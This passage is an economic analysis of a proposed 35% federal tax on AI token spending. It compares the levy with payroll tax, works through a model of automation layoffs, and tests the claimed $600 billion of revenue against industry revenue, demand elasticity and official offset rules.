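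Deductions give AI much less of an advantage. An employer deducts both wages and token bills from its taxable profit in the year it pays them, so at the 21% federal corporate rate, a dollar spent on either saves 21 cents of tax. Companies once had to spread the deduction for most purchased software and equipment over several years, but under a 2025 law they can usually deduct the full cost at once.

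Some economists nevertheless think capital has a large tax advantage. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that US taxes took about 25% of the return to labour, but only about 5% of the return to equipment and software. Michel disputes the comparison in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, noting that employers can also deduct wages in full. In his Cato survey, he argues that such figures mostly reflect the timing of deductions, and that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40%. His figure for capital combines the corporate tax with shareholders' taxes on dividends and gains.

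Michel is right that immediate deduction is not a special tax break for machines. But top rates are a poor guide to ordinary cases. A worker earning $80,000 faces a rate far below the top one, and a large share of American stocks is held by pension funds and other investors that owe little or no tax on dividends. Wages probably do bear more tax than AI, mainly because of payroll tax, but economists disagree about how much more.

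If Bridgewater's principle means equal rates, a dollar of AI work should be taxed at 15.3%, the payroll tax rate on a dollar of wages. A 35% tax is more than twice that. To justify 35% as equal treatment, the firm would have to count workers' income tax too, and then also count the income and corporate taxes that AI companies and their employees already pay on the money they receive for tokens.

### An $80,000 job and a $5,000 model

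Taxing AI at the same rate as labor would raise less revenue if AI does the same work for less money. Suppose a company pays an employee $80,000 a year. The combined payroll tax is $12,240, split equally between employer and employee, and the employer's total cost is $86,120. If an AI system does the same work for $5,000, a 35% tax raises $1,750. The government collects $10,490 less, even though the AI tax rate is more than twice the payroll tax rate.

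The difference grows as AI gets cheaper:

| Annual cost of the AI | Revenue at 35% | Rate that would raise $12,240 |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $12,250 | 35% |
| $20,000 | $7,000 | 61% |
| $5,000 | $1,750 | 245% |
| $1,000 | $350 | 1,224% |

So a 35% tax replaces the payroll tax only if the AI costs about $35,000, or 44% of the salary. If the AI costs $5,000, the rate has to be 245%. Replacing the worker's income tax as well, which for a single person without children is about $8,800 in 2026, would raise the rate to about 420%.

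The shortfall would be large at national scale. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the federal government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, compared with $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government. If AI replaced a tenth of the wages behind that $1.8 trillion, at the same cost relative to wages as in the example, the government would lose $180 billion in payroll tax and collect about $26 billion from a 35% levy.

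There are good reasons not to aim for equal revenue, even though these figures make 35% look far too low. The first is that a tax on tokens applies to all AI use, most of which may not replace any workers. A shopkeeper who would never have hired a translator might pay $50 for an AI translation of her catalogue that is worth $100 to her in extra sales. A 245% tax would raise the price to $172.50, so she would go without the translation. The government would collect nothing, and she would lose the $50 net benefit.

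The target rate would also rise with every improvement in AI. If the cost of the work fell from $5,000 to $1,000, the tax would still be $12,240, so the buyer's bill would fall from $17,240 to $13,240. The work would take a fifth of the resources, but the people deciding whether to use AI would see their bill fall by less than a quarter.

Workers who pay Social Security taxes earn larger pensions, so when a model replaces a worker, the government loses payroll tax revenue but also owes less in future benefits. If the worker finds another job, the payroll tax on the new wage replaces part of the lost revenue. The government also taxes any of the employer's saving that becomes profit. If the employer keeps all of it, the 21% corporate tax comes to about $17,000, although competition may force the employer to pass the saving on to customers.

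Setting the rate high enough to raise equal revenue would not protect the job either. Even at 245%, the AI costs $17,240, compared with $86,120 for the worker, and at 35% it costs $6,750. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* presents its tax as a small price on replacing people that would lead companies to think harder about when to use AI. That could work where the two options cost nearly the same, but it gives an employer choosing between $6,750 and $86,120 little reason to reconsider.

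The right rate depends on whether the tax is meant to replace revenue, protect jobs or treat workers fairly. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel criticise politicians for debating which tax to use before deciding what it was for. If the aim is only to fund the government as wages shrink, the government can tax a broader base, such as consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing, and the rate on tokens need not match any particular benchmark.

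### A tax on the harm from layoffs

A tax rate can also be based on harm. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for damage they do to others and would otherwise ignore, as a carbon tax does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) apply this idea to automation in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They argue that workers are also customers, so a company that lays people off reduces other companies' sales, and that no company takes this into account.

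Their model has a single industry of N identical firms. People do every task at first, for a wage w, and AI can do each task for a smaller cost c. Each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. The easy tasks come first, and each further one costs more to integrate, at a pace set by a number k. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or government support. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and in the basic version the owners spend none of theirs there. The lost sales from automating one task are therefore:

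ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Suppose an industry has seven competing firms, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these values for illustration, not as estimates. A worker who loses an $80,000 job is then $56,000 poorer and spends $28,000 less in the industry. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that cut the job loses $4,000 and its rivals together lose $24,000.

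Automating the job saves the firm $75,000 in running costs. It will keep automating until the cost of integrating the next task reaches $71,000, which is the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. If the seven owners decided together, they would subtract the whole $28,000 and stop at $47,000. In general, with s = w − c for the saving, the fractions automated are:

- (s − ℓ/N)/k when each firm decides alone;
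- (s − ℓ)/k when the firms maximise their joint profit.

In this example, firms automate about 50% more than is good for their owners as a group. With very many firms and AI that costs 30% of the wage, they automate twice as much. Workers and owners both end up poorer than if the firms had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each firm does better by automating, no matter what its rivals do. A monopolist doesn't automate too much, because it bears the whole loss of sales itself. The excess grows with the number of competitors.

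Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then test several remedies. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision, because the choice that maximises profit also maximises 65% of profit. A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates. Giving workers shares in the firms narrows the gap, since some of the profit returns as spending, but in general cannot close it. That is relevant to Bridgewater, which would spend the tax on shares for citizens. Of the policies they examine, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem, and it should equal the loss that falls on rivals:

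τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the example, τ is $24,000 per job, or 480% of the $5,000 AI bill. A 35% tax would be correct only if displaced workers recovered about 95% of their lost pay. If they recovered all of it, the correct tax would be zero. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, and the correct policy in the model would be a subsidy.

The main objection concerns that recovery, because the model measures spending in only one industry and money that leaves it may be spent elsewhere. The firm's owners can spend or invest what they save, and if competition lowers prices, customers have more left to spend on other things. The Federal Reserve can also cut interest rates when total spending is weak. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for some spending by owners in an extension, which shrinks the gap. They answer the hope of better jobs with evidence that people who lost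 their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. That evidence is strong for those workers, but the size of the tax depends on total wages, including the wages of anyone hired for new work that AI creates.

The way the model counts losses is also a problem. In its basic version, firms always produce the same quantity, so weaker demand only lowers prices, and buyers gain whatever sellers lose on each unit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that counting in dollars understates consumers' gains when AI raises output, but it seems to understate them in the basic version too. The argument is more convincing for a slump in which firms cannot sell what they make and leave workers and machines idle, but the model does not include such a slump.

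Even someone who accepts the result would have trouble turning it into a token tax. The corrective tax applies to each job replaced, and the model assumes that every automated task displaces one worker, but real jobs combine many tasks. Gulf Today's *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg editorial, accepts the distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, but argues that building it into policy would be nearly impossible. An accountant who automates data entry and uses the time to advise more clients would owe Bridgewater's 35% tax but no corrective tax.

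Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would have the tax authority estimate automation from payroll records, company reports and audits of purchases. They argue that a rough tax is still worthwhile because the damage grows with the square of the gap, so the first reductions help most. This is a reasonable defence of an imprecise tax on layoffs, but a weaker one of a tax on every token, which would also discourage harmless uses.

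### The choice of 35%

No public account explains why Bridgewater chose 35%. Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net report the rate but give no reason for it. If the firm has published its reasoning, it is probably in the August paper.

Bridgewater's 35% rate is equal or close to several other figures. The federal corporate tax rate was 35% until the end of 2017. A 35% tax added to the price makes up 26% of what the buyer pays, close to the 25% estimate for the tax on labour. Using illustrative values, *The AI Layoff Trap* calculates a corrective tax of exactly 35% of the replaced worker's wage in an industry with very many firms. If AI costs 30% of that wage, the same tax is 117% of the price of the AI. Nothing connects Bridgewater's rate to any of these figures, and Bridgewater could have chosen it simply because it is round and raises a great deal of money.

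The revenue estimate depends heavily on the tax rate. If AI use stayed the same at any rate, each percentage point would raise about $17 billion, and a tax at the 15.3% payroll rate, the simplest reading of Bridgewater's principle, would raise about $262 billion instead of $600 billion.

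## Checking the $600 billion figure

Bridgewater's calculation isn't public. If the tax didn't reduce AI use, raising $600 billion at a 35% rate would require $1.714 trillion of taxable spending. The estimate is plausible only if customers will spend that much on AI, which depends on how many years and which countries it covers.

### What the 35% is a share of

The press accounts don't specify whether the 35% tax would be added to the seller's price, as American sales taxes are, or would be 35% of the total the customer pays, including the tax.

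| | 35% added to the seller's price | 35% of the full price |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep | $1.714 trillion | $1.114 trillion |
| Government receives | $0.600 trillion | $0.600 trillion |
| Customers pay | $2.314 trillion | $1.714 trillion |
| Tax relative to the seller's price | 35% | 54% |

Company accounts and market forecasts show what sellers receive, and by that measure the second version would raise $600 billion from an AI industry about a third smaller. It is also a much heavier tax, because a customer would have to pay about $154 for the seller to keep $100.

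Adding the tax to the price is the more natural interpretation, and Irwin and colleagues use it. The calculations below also add the tax to the price unless otherwise noted.

### One year's revenue or a running total

"By 2030" could mean that the government collects $600 billion in 2030 alone or that it collects $600 billion in total from 2027 to 2030. The second reading requires taxable spending to average about $430 billion a year.

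Suppose customers spend $150 billion on AI in 2026, and spending then grows by the same percentage every year. The table shows how fast it has to grow under each reading.

| | Annual reading: spending | Annual reading: tax | Cumulative reading: spending | Cumulative reading: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $150 billion | none | $150 billion | none |
| 2027 | $276 billion | $97 billion | $220 billion | $77 billion |
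| 2028 | $507 billion | $177 billion | $323 billion | $113 billion |
| 2029 | $932 billion | $326 billion | $474 billion | $166 billion |
| 2030 | $1,714 billion | $600 billion | $696 billion | $244 billion |
| Growth per year | 84% | | 47% | |

On the annual reading, spending in 2030 is about two and a half times as high, and sellers' revenue has to grow by 84% a year, or by 65% if the 35% is a share of the full price.

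Under the cumulative reading, the required growth also depends on when the tax starts. Congress is unlikely to have a tax running by January 2027, and the tax in Casar's bill would take effect a year after the bill became law. If collection starts in 2028, spending has to grow by 53% a year for the tax to raise $600 billion by the end of 2030. If the tax starts in 2027 but "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, the required growth is again 84%.

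The wording doesn't settle whether the $600 billion is annual or cumulative. Market forecasters usually mean a yearly level when they say what an industry will be worth by 2030. Officials in Washington usually add up a tax's revenue over several years, though ten is more common than four. The cumulative reading is weakly favoured because the tax would raise $1.2 trillion over the four years on the annual path, and a firm arguing for the tax would have had good reason to mention the larger number.

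### How much customers spend on AI now

The $150 billion is an illustration, and no company or agency publishes the true figure. The best evidence comes from the largest sellers' disclosures in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced in early April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Microsoft put its AI business at $37 billion a year, and Amazon's chief executive put its cloud division's AI sales at more than $15 billion.

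Google's AI revenue is harder to estimate. Google Cloud had sales of $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, but that includes ordinary storage, databases and office software. Google also earns money from AI through search advertising, but its accounts don't separate that money from other advertising revenue.

The four disclosed figures add up to $106 billion, but this total isn't the same as customers' spending for the year. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December, it sells $24 billion over the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $36 billion. A growing company's annualised revenue will usually be lower than the full year's sales if it is calculated in spring, and will be higher if it is calculated in December.

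Adding developers' revenue to cloud companies' revenue also counts some money twice. If a customer pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI spends $50 of it renting Microsoft's computers, the two companies report $150 of revenue between them. A tax on the final bill would apply only to the $100.

### Sales through partners

Developers also disagree about how to count what they sell through cloud companies. Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude use through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $25. Anthropic can report $100 of revenue and count the $25 as a selling cost (gross reporting), or it can report only the $75 it keeps (net reporting). The bank's use and Anthropic's profit are the same either way.

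Accounting rules generally let a company report the full $100 if it controls the service before the customer receives it, for instance because it sets the price and is responsible for making the service work. If it only supplies the partner, it reports what the partner pays. Under many contracts it is debatable which case applies, so two companies can report similar sales differently.

In April, OpenAI's head of revenue told staff in a memo that Anthropic's annualised revenue figure was about $8 billion too high because it counted sales through Amazon and Google in full, while OpenAI reported its sales through Microsoft net. The $8 billion figure comes from a competitor and deserves some caution, but the two companies do use different methods. On OpenAI's method, Anthropic's $30 billion would have been about $22 billion, slightly below OpenAI's $24 billion rather than above it.

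Gross reporting is closer to the right measure for a token tax, because the government would tax the customer's payment and net figures leave out the partner's share. But an analyst who uses gross figures for developers must leave those sales out of the cloud companies' totals to avoid counting them twice.

### The growth each starting point requires

The required growth is sensitive to the starting point. The lowest starting point below includes only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the next adds Microsoft and Amazon without removing the double counting.

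| Spending in 2026 | Growth per year, annual reading | Growth per year, cumulative reading |
|---|---|---|
| $54 billion | 137% | 103% |
| $106 billion | 101% | 65% |
| $150 billion | 84% | 47% |
| $250 billion | 62% | 23% |

Spending would therefore have to double every year from the disclosed $106 billion to reach the annual reading. That figure is probably too low for 2026 as a whole, despite the double counting. It dates from the spring, when Anthropic's sales had more than tripled in about three months, and it omits Google, the Chinese developers and every smaller company that sells AI. A reasonable guess for the full year is $150 billion, though it could easily be wrong by $50 billion either way.

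Growth of 84% a year would be slow by the leading developers' recent standards. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. But fast growth is harder to sustain from $150 billion than from $2 billion, and very few businesses that large have managed it.

The nearest precedent is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on. Its data-centre sales rose from $15 billion to $115 billion in two financial years, and then by another 68% to about $194 billion in the year that ended in January 2026. The annual reading requires growth faster than that 68% for four years in a row, from a somewhat higher starting point. Amazon's cloud division, a more ordinary success, grew by about 37% a year between 2017 and 2021, from $17 billion to $62 billion, which is slower than even the cumulative reading requires.

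Falling token prices make it harder for spending to grow by 84% a year. If the average price halves annually, customers have to buy 3.7 times as many tokens each year as the year before to reach that rate. By 2030 they would be using about 183 times as many as in 2026. That is possible, since software agents can use thousands of times more tokens than a person typing questions, but it is far from guaranteed.

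### Forecasts for 2030

In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, a useful benchmark because companies raising money rarely set low targets. The annual reading would require about six companies of that size. The cumulative reading would require two and a half, which is much more plausible with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft competing for the same customers. Analysts at the bank HSBC forecast in November 2025 that OpenAI's 2030 revenue would be lower, at about $213 billion.

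Forecasts for the whole industry vary enormously, mostly because they measure different things. The research firm Gartner forecast in January 2026 that the world would spend $2.5 trillion on AI during the year. A 35% tax on all of that would raise $885 billion in 2026, so someone who saw only the headline might think Bridgewater's estimate was timid. Gartner's breakdown gives a different impression:

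| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers and chips | $1,366 billion | $1,748 billion |
| Services, such as consulting | $589 billion | $761 billion |
| Software with AI in it | $452 billion | $636 billion |
| AI models | $26 billion | $43 billion |
| Everything else | $94 billion | $148 billion |
| Total | $2,528 billion | $3,337 billion |

More than half of the 2026 total is infrastructure, which AI companies buy in order to sell AI use later. Taxing both the servers and the tokens would charge customers twice for the same thing. AI models, the category closest to what a token tax would cover, account for only $26 billion. That figure was already too low by April, when Anthropic's annualized sales alone exceeded it.

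If the government could tax the full price of software with AI in it, as well as the models, taxable spending would start at about $479 billion instead of $150 billion. It would then have to grow by 38% a year to reach $1.714 trillion in 2030, and Gartner expects it to grow by 42% in 2027. Revenue of $600 billion a year is therefore within reach if the tax base is very broad. However, most of the tax would fall on spreadsheets, accounting programs and other software that people bought long before it contained AI.

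Two forecasts from 2025 also reach the trillions with broad definitions. Morgan Stanley expected generative AI to produce about $1.1 trillion of revenue in 2028, but more than half of that came from consumer business such as online shopping and search advertising. If all that revenue were taxable, spending would need to grow by only 25% a year after 2028 to satisfy the annual reading. The consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing power, and expected it to fall $800 billion short even after counting what companies could save by using AI. The remaining $1.2 trillion is well below $1.714 trillion, though slightly above the $1.114 trillion that sellers would keep if the 35% were a share of the full price.

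### American spending and world spending

All these figures are global. If the United States taxed AI where customers use it, as Irwin and colleagues recommend, the tax base would exclude foreign customers' spending.

No developer publishes a full breakdown of AI sales by country. Microsoft makes about half of its total sales in the United States, and half is a reasonable assumption for AI too. American customers would then account for $75 billion of the $150 billion in 2026. For the tax to raise $600 billion in 2030 from them alone, their spending would have to grow by 119% a year. The cumulative reading would require 84% a year, the same rate that the annual reading requires when foreign customers are included.

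Another check is the size of the American economy, which produces about $32 trillion a year. If that grows by 4% a year in dollar terms, it will reach about $37 trillion in 2030. Spending of $1.714 trillion by American customers would be 4.6% of that. For comparison, Gartner estimates that the world will spend about $1.4 trillion on all software in 2026.

Spending on AI could exceed the software budget if employers paid for it out of their wage bills. American wages and salaries total roughly $13 trillion a year. If AI cost half as much as the staff it replaced, $1.714 trillion of spending would replace $3.4 trillion in wages, about a quarter of the total. If it cost $5,000 for each $80,000 job, as in the previous section's example, the same spending would buy $27 trillion worth of work, twice the entire wage bill. At that price, AI would have to do a huge amount of work that nobody is paid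 for today. The annual reading is more plausible if AI replaces a lot of labour and stays expensive, but competition between developers makes that less likely.

### Bridgewater's own forecasts

Bridgewater's public pages contain no forecast of AI revenue for 2030 or any other year, but they do include one for investment. In *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, Jensen expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. He thought their spending would keep growing faster than analysts forecast, because demand for computing power was well ahead of supply. The Asia Business Daily reported on this client letter on 24 February in *World's Largest Hedge Fund on AI Boom*.

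Jensen's $650 billion is what four companies spend on data centres and equipment, including computers for advertising, social media and ordinary cloud services. It is separate from the $600 billion revenue estimate, and a token tax would not apply to it. The investment is still relevant because the companies eventually need customers to pay for it.

To estimate roughly what those customers would have to pay, suppose the four companies invest $650 billion every year from 2026 to 2030 and their equipment lasts five years. By 2030 they would be writing off $650 billion a year. If electricity, staff and profit added another $650 billion, they would need about $1.3 trillion of annual sales. An analyst who assumed that the investment would pay off could therefore arrive at a tax base in the trillions, as the annual reading requires. In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts calculated a lower requirement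 of about $650 billion of additional revenue a year for the industry to earn a 10% return on its investment through 2030. That is close to the cumulative path's $696 billion for 2030.

But investments can fail to earn the revenue that would justify them. Jensen wrote of "significant risks" if the AI investments don't fully pay off. He noted that shares in Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD had each fallen by more than 10% after small disappointments in their AI businesses. He also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic needed a convincing path to huge profits to justify their valuations, and that some or most of those profits would come at other companies' expense. If customers pay for an AI agent by cancelling other software, AI sales can grow without customers spending more overall. That switch would raise token tax revenue, but the government would lose some corporate tax from the software companies.

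Bridgewater has been more specific about economic growth. In the same letter, Jensen estimated that technology investment had added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025 and would add a full point in 2026. Danny DeBois, who co-wrote the August paper, also wrote with Jensen in January that AI investment would significantly support growth in the coming years, according to Bridgewater's list of its AI research. These forecasts show the firm's optimism about the building boom, but they cannot be converted into estimates of token sales.

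By 28 July, a week before the August paper, Jensen was more worried about sales. According to Bridgewater, his call that day covered threats to the leading laboratories' revenue and a coming "crunch for capital". The firm's list describes a "growing risk of slowing revenue growth" even as the models probably keep improving.

The warning is hard to reconcile with the annual reading but doesn't rule it out. Growth could slow from more than 200% a year to 84% and still produce $600 billion in 2030. Jensen was also discussing the leading laboratories, and money they lose to other AI companies would stay in the tax base. But competition from cheaper models can shrink the base. If customers moved half of their use to models at a tenth of the price, their bill for the same number of tokens would fall by 45%, and so would the tax. A shortage of capital would also limit how many data centres the industry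 could build, and so how many tokens it could sell.

### Comparison with federal tax receipts

Federal receipts give a sense of how large the proposed tax is. The table uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for 2026.

| | Receipts in 2026 | $600 billion in one year | $150 billion, the yearly average of the cumulative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | $404 billion | 149% | 37% |
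| Payroll tax | $1.8 trillion | 33% | 8% |
| All federal revenue | $5.6 trillion | 11% | 3% |

If the $600 billion is an annual figure, a tax on one group of products would raise 50% more than the tax on all American corporate profits. Growth in other tax receipts will narrow the gap a little by 2030. If corporate tax receipts grow by 4% a year with the economy, they will reach about $473 billion, and $600 billion would be 27% more than that.

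All federal excise taxes together, on gasoline, alcohol, tobacco, air tickets and other items, raise roughly $100 billion a year, far less than $600 billion. If the $600 billion is a cumulative total, the token tax would overtake them in 2028, when it would raise $113 billion, and by 2030 it would raise about half as much as the corporate tax. Even on this reading, it would be one of the largest new federal taxes in decades.

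### Which reading fits better

The evidence favours the cumulative reading, but not by enough to conclude that Bridgewater meant it. A worldwide total of about $700 billion in 2030 is consistent with OpenAI's target and a few rivals of similar size, and the required growth of 47% a year allows for the slowdown Jensen warned about. The annual reading requires $1.714 trillion in a single year, more than Bain expected the whole world to provide. That reading is realistic only if the tax covers the full price of software with AI in it, or if employers shift a large part of their wage bills to AI that remains expensive.

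Bridgewater may have assumed that. The firm expects AI to displace many workers, and $600 billion is probably the top of its range. If the tax covers only what American customers spend on models and subscriptions, $600 billion is a high estimate for total revenue over four years and a very unlikely one for 2030 alone, even before accounting for customers who buy less because of the tax.

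## Adjusting the figure for lower use and lost revenue elsewhere

The calculations so far assume that a 35% tax wouldn't reduce how much AI customers buy, but some would buy less. The government would also collect less income and payroll tax, because money used to pay the token tax can't go to wages or profits. Official estimators would account for both effects in telling Congress how much the tax would raise.

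### How much purchases fall when the price rises

The loss from lower use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose sellers add the whole tax to their prices, and the elasticity is the same at every price. A 35% rise is equivalent to about thirty successive rises of 1%. With an elasticity of 1, each of them removes about 1% of the purchases that remain, so customers end up buying 74% as much as before. For an elasticity of e, the formula is:

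revenue = $600 billion × 1.35^(−e)

| Elasticity | Fall in purchases | Sellers keep | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static estimate) | none | $1.714 trillion | $600 billion |
| 0.5 | 14% | $1.475 trillion | $516 billion |
| 1 | 26% | $1.270 trillion | $444 billion |
| 2 | 45% | $0.941 trillion | $329 billion |

Here, "purchases" means the amount spent before tax. A customer that switches from a $10 model to a $1 model cuts its purchases by 90%, even if it processes the same number of tokens.

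With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same $1.714 trillion in total as they would without the tax, so sellers lose exactly what the government gains. If Bridgewater meant 35% of the price including tax, the tax adds 54% to the seller's price, and the same elasticity leaves $390 billion.

None of these elasticities is high enough to make the tax self-defeating. Even at an elasticity of 2, revenue would rise with the rate until the tax reached 100% of the seller's price, when it would raise about $429 billion.

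### Evidence on how AI customers respond to price

No country has tried a tax like this, so the evidence on how much it would reduce use comes from ordinary market prices. Much of it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models through one account.

The most useful estimate is by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Using data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, they estimated short-run elasticities just above 1, which they call preliminary. This supports the figure in the table's third row or a slightly lower one, such as the $431 billion given by an elasticity of 1.1.

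*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, compares models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That is an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, well below 0.5, and it would leave about $590 billion of the $600 billion estimate.

But comparing how much developers use cheap and expensive models is a poor way to predict the effect of a tax, because expensive models are usually better. Suppose one model costs ten times as much as another, and developers use both equally because the expensive one writes better code. Price would then seem not to matter, although many of the expensive model's customers might cut back if it cost 35% more. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues therefore deserves more weight.

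*State of AI* reports that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists and developers running automated jobs tend to use cheap models. A percentage tax would collect most of its revenue from the customers with the largest bills. If those are mainly businesses that care little about price, lower use would reduce revenue by less than an average elasticity implies.

Firms can cut their use more, however, once they have had time to adapt. In the first month of a tax, a software firm can do little except pay it or use the AI model less. Within a year or two, it can shorten the text it sends to the model, store answers to common questions and give simple tasks to a smaller model. An elasticity that starts at 1 could therefore be higher by 2030.

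Both studies also cover AI that developers buy by the token, so they provide little evidence about subscriptions. A subscriber whose fee rises from $20 to $27 a month can't save money by asking fewer questions, only by cancelling or moving to a cheaper plan.

### Using less AI and switching suppliers

A customer who switches from one model to another may still pay the tax. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took usage from competing models. Many apps used several models at once. If the elasticities just above 1 include switching between models, they overstate how much a tax on every model would reduce total purchases, and an elasticity of 0.5 may be more accurate.

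A customer who switches to a supplier outside the tax may use as much AI as before, but the government collects nothing. Existing prices can't show how many customers would switch to foreign sellers or run models on their own machines, because neither option has a tax advantage yet. This loss therefore has to be subtracted separately. With an elasticity of 1, revenue falls from $444 billion to $400 billion if a tenth of the remaining spending escapes the tax, and to $356 billion if a fifth does.

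Congress can recover revenue lost to untaxed suppliers by widening the tax base, but if customers are using less AI, the main remedy is a lower rate. Untaxed AI can also replace workers as easily as taxed AI.

Some evidence suggests that a mass move to open-weight models is unlikely. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 90% less than equally intelligent closed models, which only their developer and its partners can offer. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at an average price six times that of open ones. Customers who already turn down such a large saving must value something else, such as quality or reliability. If the tax applied only to closed models, they would cost about eight times as much as open ones, instead of six times.

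Customers who already use open-weight models through a hosting company are the most likely to leave, since they could run the same models themselves. On Nagle and Yue's averages, they buy 20% of the tokens but account for only about 4% of spending. If all of them left, the government would lose roughly $24 billion of the $600 billion.

That may be too reassuring. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, by Nagle and Yue's estimate, and a small developer using it has little reason to buy its own machines. A bank that processes billions of tokens a day can spread the cost of the machines over far more use, and could pay for many engineers with the money it saved by avoiding a 35% tax on its AI bill.

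### The official deduction for other taxes

Some of the money the token tax collected would replace other federal revenue. The Congressional Budget Office explains that taxes on goods and services tend to reduce the income of workers and business owners, who then pay less income and payroll tax. To allow for this, it long subtracted a standard 25%, so a tax that collected $100 billion counted as $75 billion of new revenue. Estimators make this adjustment after allowing for lower purchases.

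Suppose an insurer pays $35 million in token tax. It can deduct the tax from its taxable profit, so at the 21% corporate rate it owes $7.35 million less in corporate tax. If it pays smaller bonuses instead of accepting a lower profit, the government loses income and payroll tax on the bonuses. The Tax Foundation (2026), which makes a similar adjustment in its own model, says such taxes come out of business revenue before companies pay wages and profits.

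The same logic applies when customers bear the cost. Official estimators assume the tax doesn't change the size of the economy, so if households spend $100 more on AI because of the tax, they spend $100 less on other things. Restaurants and shops then have less to pay out in taxable wages and profits.

The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the revenue from tax bills for Congress, now calculates a separate offset percentage for each year. *Income and Payroll Tax Offsets to Changes in Excise Tax Revenues* (2023) lists 24.2% for 2025, 26.6% for 2026 and 26.1% for 2030. The committee attributed the jump after 2025 to tax provisions that were due to expire that year. The government loses more from each dollar of lost income when income tax rates are higher.

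Congress has since removed most of the reason for that jump. The tax law of July 2025 made the temporary income tax provisions of 2017 permanent (Brookings, 2026). The committee issued another table in March 2024, according to the page for its *New Income And Payroll Tax Offsets To Changes In Excise Tax Revenues* (2016), but that table also predates the new law. The 2025 figure of 24.2% is therefore probably closer to today's correct percentage than the committee's projection for 2030.

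With an elasticity of 1, the deduction is $108 billion, which reduces the $444 billion of token tax to $337 billion of new revenue, or 56% of Bridgewater's figure. If the $600 billion is for a single year, the deduction is slightly larger than the $106 billion that all federal excise taxes raised in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

If Congress set aside all $444 billion in token tax revenue to buy shares, the lost revenue behind the deduction would leave a $108 billion gap elsewhere in the budget. Congress would have to fill it with borrowing, other taxes or spending cuts.

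The official method also leaves out a possible gain in revenue. If the tax led an employer to keep the $80,000 worker in the earlier example, the government would give up $1,750 in token tax but keep $12,240 in payroll tax. Estimators who hold total employment fixed would not count that payroll tax as a gain, because they assume the worker would otherwise have found another job. But where AI costs nearly as much as the worker, lower AI use could increase federal revenue.

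### The effect on AI investment

The elasticity formula changes only the price of AI. It takes the quality of the models and the growth of the industry as given, although both depend on investment. According to Eastmoney's *桥水联席CIO警告：政府干预或会增加AI投资不确定性* (2026), a Chinese report on Bridgewater's July memo, the firm's investment chiefs warned that regulation could lower returns and make investors less certain. They also wrote that the AI boom now requires a great deal of capital and depends on investors' willingness to provide it.

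The memo was about regulation, at a time when Washington was watching new models more closely, but a 35% tax could lower returns more directly. For example, a data centre might sell $1 billion of AI use a year, pay $300 million in running costs and write off $500 million of equipment, leaving a profit of $200 million. If the tax reduced sales by 26%, to $741 million, running costs might fall proportionally, to $222 million. But the company has already bought the equipment, so the write-off would stay at $500 million and profit would drop to $19 million.

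Companies would respond by building less capacity. Suppose the industry has capacity for 100 units of demand and expects to need 147 next year, the growth required if the $600 billion is a four-year total. With the tax, it would need only 109, so it would add 9 units instead of 47. After the first year, it would add about 26% less each year than it would have without the tax. The real drop would be gentler, since customers take time to adjust and companies would anticipate the tax, but investment could still fall much more sharply than sales.

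Lower investment would reduce revenue further. If it slowed the growth of AI spending from 47% to 42% a year, the four-year total would fall from $600 billion to about $545 billion, before any of the deductions above. If the $600 billion is for 2030 alone, a slowdown from 84% to 79% would reduce it to about $540 billion.

The memo's point about uncertainty is a weaker argument against the tax. A known rate is easier to plan for than a rule that might delay a new model by months. Investors would face the most uncertainty while Congress debated the tax, and again whenever it considered raising the rate.

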